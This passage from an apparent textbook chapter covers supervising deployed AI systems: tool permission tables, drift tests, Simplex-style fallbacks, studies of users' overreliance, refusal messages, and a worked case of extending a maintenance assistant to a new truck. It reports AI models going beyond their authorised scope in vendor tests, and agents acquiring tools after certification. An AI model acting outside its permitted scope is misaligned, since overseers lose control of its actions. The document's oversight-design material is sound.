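This test and AbstentionBench show that a model can decline most of the questions put to it, but neither measured what people do after a refusal. It is a reasonable guess that users then ignore the model, and a workshop could check this by comparing use of the assistant at two thresholds.

An organisation can reduce unnecessary refusals by setting different confidence thresholds for different questions. If the assistant points to the wrong chapter, the mechanic loses a minute, so a threshold of 50% may be enough. A wrong brake setting can kill someone, so questions about brake settings need a much higher threshold. Instead of only refusing, the assistant can ask "Which variant?", which may give it enough information to answer, or open the manual at the most relevant page, which saves the mechanic most of the search.

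## Supervising the system in use

A scope gate and an abstention threshold depend on conditions that can change after a system enters service. The organisation that approved the system must therefore limit what the system can do, monitor these conditions, and switch to a fallback when they no longer hold. It must also check that people catch the remaining errors and decide when to change the operating domain.

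### Limiting actions

The maintenance assistant has so far only written answers. Suppose that the workshop now connects it to the parts store and to the trucks' diagnostic ports. A wrong answer could then become a wrong order before anyone has read it. The assistant should have only the permissions that its approved tasks need:

| Tool | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manual search | Read the current editions for approved variants | An old edition may contain an old setting |
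| Diagnostic port | Read fault codes, but never clear them | Clearing a code can hide a fault from the next mechanic |
| Parts store | Draft an order for a mechanic to submit | A person sees the part number first |
| Email and internet | None | No approved task needs them |

Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. When a model uses a tool, it writes a request, and a separate program carries it out. That program can reject anything not on the list, and the parts store can refuse orders from the assistant's account. Both checks work even if the model ignores its instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

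Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An assistant that can see which trucks are out of service and can also send messages could reveal a unit's readiness to an outsider.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that they don't support broad claims about how agents will behave in service. With mature methods, testers could support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a bounded mission or that software enforces certain constraints while it runs. They also warned that agents may select new tools, or gain subordinate agents, after certification. The approval should therefore include the permission list, so that nobody can add a tool without reopening the approval.

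These limits do nothing about a wrong torque figure, because the mechanic applies it by hand.

### Watching for drift

For the image model, software can compare each reading of altitude, angle and light with the written range. It should treat a missing reading as out of range, or a broken altimeter would remove the altitude limit. It should withhold labels as soon as a reading is out of range but restore them slowly. Otherwise, labels could switch on and off every few seconds when a drone flies at about 1,200 metres, the highest permitted altitude.

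Some changes in operating conditions affect the system without crossing any written limit. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force, warns of gradual drift caused by changing landscapes, dirty sensors or updates to a sensor's software. A simple test can detect many such changes if the brigade applies it to enough pictures.

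Suppose that the image model's scope gate refuses 5% of permitted pictures under normal conditions. Each week, the brigade takes one picture from each of 400 drone passes that met every written limit, which keeps the results roughly independent. It expects 20 refusals, and chance alone gives a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 4.36. The test statistic is

z = (refusals observed − refusals expected) / standard deviation

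If the gate refuses 34 pictures one week, z is 14 / 4.36, or 3.2. Chance alone would produce 34 or more refusals in about one week in 500, so somebody should inspect the cameras.

A film of dirt that builds up slowly is harder to detect. Suppose that the gate refuses 27, 28, 26 and 29 pictures in four successive weeks. The weekly values of z are 1.6, 1.8, 1.4 and 2.1, and none reaches an alarm level of 3. But together the four weeks contain 110 refusals in 1,600 pictures, against an expected 80. The standard deviation over the four weeks is 8.72, so z is 3.4. The brigade should therefore run the test on both single weeks and longer periods.

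A lower alarm level would detect drift sooner but cause more false alarms. A brigade that tests eight quantities every week runs 416 tests a year. With no drift, it would get roughly nine or ten false alarms a year at a level of 2, and about one every two years at a level of 3.

The test shows only that the pictures have changed. The labels may still be right, and answers can become wrong without any change in the inputs, as when the army revises a torque setting. Somebody must therefore check a random sample of answers against the current manual. For the image model, the sample should include pictures with no labels, because analysts may never open those and would then miss any vehicles the model failed to label.

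The monitor needs testing too. The National Academies chapter recommends making a model fail through a simulated attack and checking that the monitor detects the failure. The brigade could run a similar test by blurring recorded pictures.

### Switching to a fallback

Engineers have a well-developed method for supervising machines that move, called run-time assurance. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify does the normal work. A monitor checks it, and a simple, verified controller takes over if the monitor detects a problem. Engineers therefore need to thoroughly verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but not every decision of the complex one. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, and the standard ASTM F3269 describes the method for aircraft.

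The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose that a neural network steers a drone at 20 metres per second towards a sector it must not enter. The monitor and switch take half a second, and the simple controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The drone needs

v·t + v² / (2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 60 metres

to stop. The monitor must therefore act at least 60 metres before the boundary, plus a margin for wind and errors in the drone's position.

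The maintenance assistant has no equivalent safe controller. Engineers can calculate how a drone will brake and choose a place where it can safely hover, but no simple program can safely answer every question a mechanic might type. The program can always refuse, which prevents a wrong answer but leaves the mechanic with an unfinished repair. The closest equivalent is a table of approved torque settings, and a person has to take over for any question the table doesn't cover.

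The supervisor's time is limited. If mechanics ask 200 questions a day, the gate refuses 7%, and each refusal takes the supervisor five minutes, refusals take up 70 minutes a day. If an alarm shuts down the whole assistant, all 200 questions would go to the supervisor and take almost 17 hours. The workshop should therefore be able to turn off the assistant for a single truck or type of question, and mechanics should still practise working from the manual.

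### Whether people notice confident errors

Some wrong answers will pass every automatic check, and then only the user can catch them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, provide some of the best recent military evidence on whether users catch such errors. In May 2025 they asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to judge ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of the wings and tail. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated civilians from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

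In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against a guide. When the AI's advice in those rounds was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, but these figures are doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadets' 516 trials are almost as many as the roughly 524 in which they should have received any AI advice. The analysis therefore probably includes cadets who were right at first and kept their answer. Likewise, the 8.3% may be too low because it probably includes cadets whose first answer was already wrong and who had no reason to switch.

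The experiment can't show that military training caused the difference between the groups. The civilians scored 52% in practice, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so many had little reason to trust their own answers. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the cadets also differed from the civilians in background and took the survey three years later.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when researchers told them the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The advice was no more accurate in the first case. A general label such as "tested" could therefore mislead trained users when snow has taken the image model outside its domain. It would be safer to show whether the current picture meets the test conditions.

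The experiment took a median of 12 minutes, much less than a shift, and didn't measure whether participants noticed things the AI failed to mention. About half the advice was wrong, far more than would be acceptable in a fielded system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Restricting a system to its domain may therefore make its users less alert, because the system will be right more often.

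In the earlier example, a perfect scope gate reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 3.0%. If people catch 80% of the errors without the gate, about 1.7% of answers are wrong and go unnoticed. With the gate, the same share would go unnoticed if people caught only about 42% of errors. Only a large loss of attention would therefore cancel the benefit, though no experiment here measures how large the loss would be. Vasankari's dissertation on AI in defence, *War Machine Learning* (2026), calls the tension between reliability and oversight a "reliability-oversight paradox" and proposes a model of human support in place of simple oversight.

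Checking should take as little effort as possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting them took extra work. The maintenance assistant should therefore show the relevant manual page beside each figure it gives.

The risk of overreliance also varies by language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports an experiment in which people saw trivia questions with the beginning of a model's reply and said whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. The researchers calculated the risk by multiplying how often people relied on confident wording by how often models used it wrongly. It was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. A force that adds a language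 to the domain should therefore test both the model and its users in that language.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) report in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that earlier attempts to teach users about a model's typical errors have not fully succeeded. They found that teachable patterns of failure do exist, but that better automated ways of finding them are needed. They also propose measuring whether users can predict when the model is likely to fail. The brigade could do this at the end of its analysts' course by showing the analysts new pictures and asking which ones the model will mislabel.

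The workshop can plant wrong answers in training sessions and count how many the mechanics notice. It may have to do this on its own initiative. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined the Pentagon's process for buying software and found no fixed step to verify that meaningful human oversight is technically possible before a programme enters its execution phase.

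### Refusal messages

A refusal hands the task to a person, so the message should explain what that person can do next. It should name the limit, say whether the user can correct the problem, and identify the fallback. For example:

> This assistant can't answer because it is not approved for the Mark 2, and settings differ between variants. You can find the settings in the Mark 2 manual, and the publications clerk has the current edition. If you often need answers about this truck, you can select "Request extension".

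The system should give a different message for each cause of refusal. If the truck is approved but no manual page contains the requested figure, the system should report that, because the mechanic may need an engineer. If a monitor has shut down part of the system, the message should identify the part and when it was shut down. If every refusal looks the same, mechanics cannot tell whether rewording the question will help.

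The message should not include a tentative answer, such as "probably 85 Nm", because a mechanic in a hurry may use it. A general warning under every answer does not replace a specific refusal. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial whose title states the result, "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail".

A mechanic who learns from a precise message that the Mark 2 is the problem can type "Mark 3" instead. This risk is probably worth accepting in a workshop, since most mechanics want the right setting and the message explains why the Mark 3 setting may be wrong. A system that strangers can reach should give them less detail and record the full reason in its log.

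### Changing the domain

Frequent refusals show that people want a wider domain, but not that the model would perform well in it. Before an organisation widens the domain, it needs a trusted source of correct answers, enough test results from the new part, and a way for the software to recognise inputs that belong there. It also needs to repeat the old tests.

Inputs that the system refuses are useful for testing. Software can run the model on them without showing anyone the output, and a person can later compare the output with the correct answer. Testers can then work with questions that people really ask, with no risk that a mechanic will act on an untested answer.

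An approval should also be able to expire. Richard and colleagues treat fielding as a continuing decision, partly because an agent that stores memories can change without a declared update. They propose setting expiry conditions for the remaining uncertainty and making someone responsible for it. An update to the camera software could be one such condition for the image model.

Every new version of the model should trigger a new review of its approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models exceed their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The next version, GPT-6.1, was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI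 Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but the article gives no results on whether that version stays within scope.

A customer can't assume that a newer model will respect limits as well as its predecessor. If the supplier hosts the model, the contract should require notice before the supplier changes versions. Smaller changes may need fewer tests. For example, after a clerk replaces one manual page, testers can check the questions that depend on that page and a sample of the rest.

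Users can also widen the domain informally by entering a false variant. This is obvious in the log if the assistant refused the same question a minute earlier under the true variant. Otherwise, supervisors may be able to detect it by comparing the log with other records. Suppose a workshop repaired six Mark 3 trucks in a month and the assistant answered 90 questions about them, while six such repairs elsewhere lead to about 20 questions. Some of the workshop's questions were probably about other trucks.

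The image model's logs might show new users, unfamiliar map areas, or labels copied into target lists from pictures that nobody opened. Copying can be a useful sign in text systems too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study of 77 people using a language model that researchers had set up to give plausible misinformation. The most reliant users often copied whole paragraphs without first trying to understand the task. Supervisors should use such signs to find out what people need rather than to punish them, because mechanics who expect punishment will hide their workarounds better.

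### An unlisted truck

A mechanic has taken a wheel off a Mark 2 and asks the assistant for the wheel-nut torque. The software takes the variant from the work order, finds that the Mark 2 isn't on the approved list, and refuses the request before the model writes anything. The refusal message refers the mechanic to the publications clerk, and the mechanic gets the current manual and finds the figure. The job takes 11 minutes longer than it would have with an answer from the assistant.

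The log records the question, the serial number, the rule that caused the refusal, the model version and the delay. The clerk adds the figure and its page number. After three months, the log contains 120 refused questions about the Mark 2, 80 for settings and 40 about procedures. The chief engineer, who is responsible for the approval, decides this is enough demand to justify a trial.

Developers add the Mark 2 manual to a test copy of the assistant and run the 120 questions through it. It answers all 40 procedure questions correctly but gets nine of the settings wrong. All nine come from a table with separate columns for early and late axles. The developers change the software so that it uses the serial number to choose the column.

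Testers then write 299 new questions about procedures and 299 about settings, having agreed in advance that a single failure will fail the whole group. The assistant gets every procedure question right but two settings questions wrong, so the settings group fails. Testers also repeat the tests for the Mark 1 and Mark 3, because a search about those trucks could now return a Mark 2 page. They find no new errors. In further tests, the assistant still declines to quote Mark 2 settings.

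The chief engineer approves the assistant for Mark 2 procedures only, and the approval lasts until the next edition of the manual or the next version of the model. When another mechanic asks for the wheel-nut torque, the assistant still declines to give a number, but it can now open the manual at the page on fitting the wheel, where the mechanic can read the figure.
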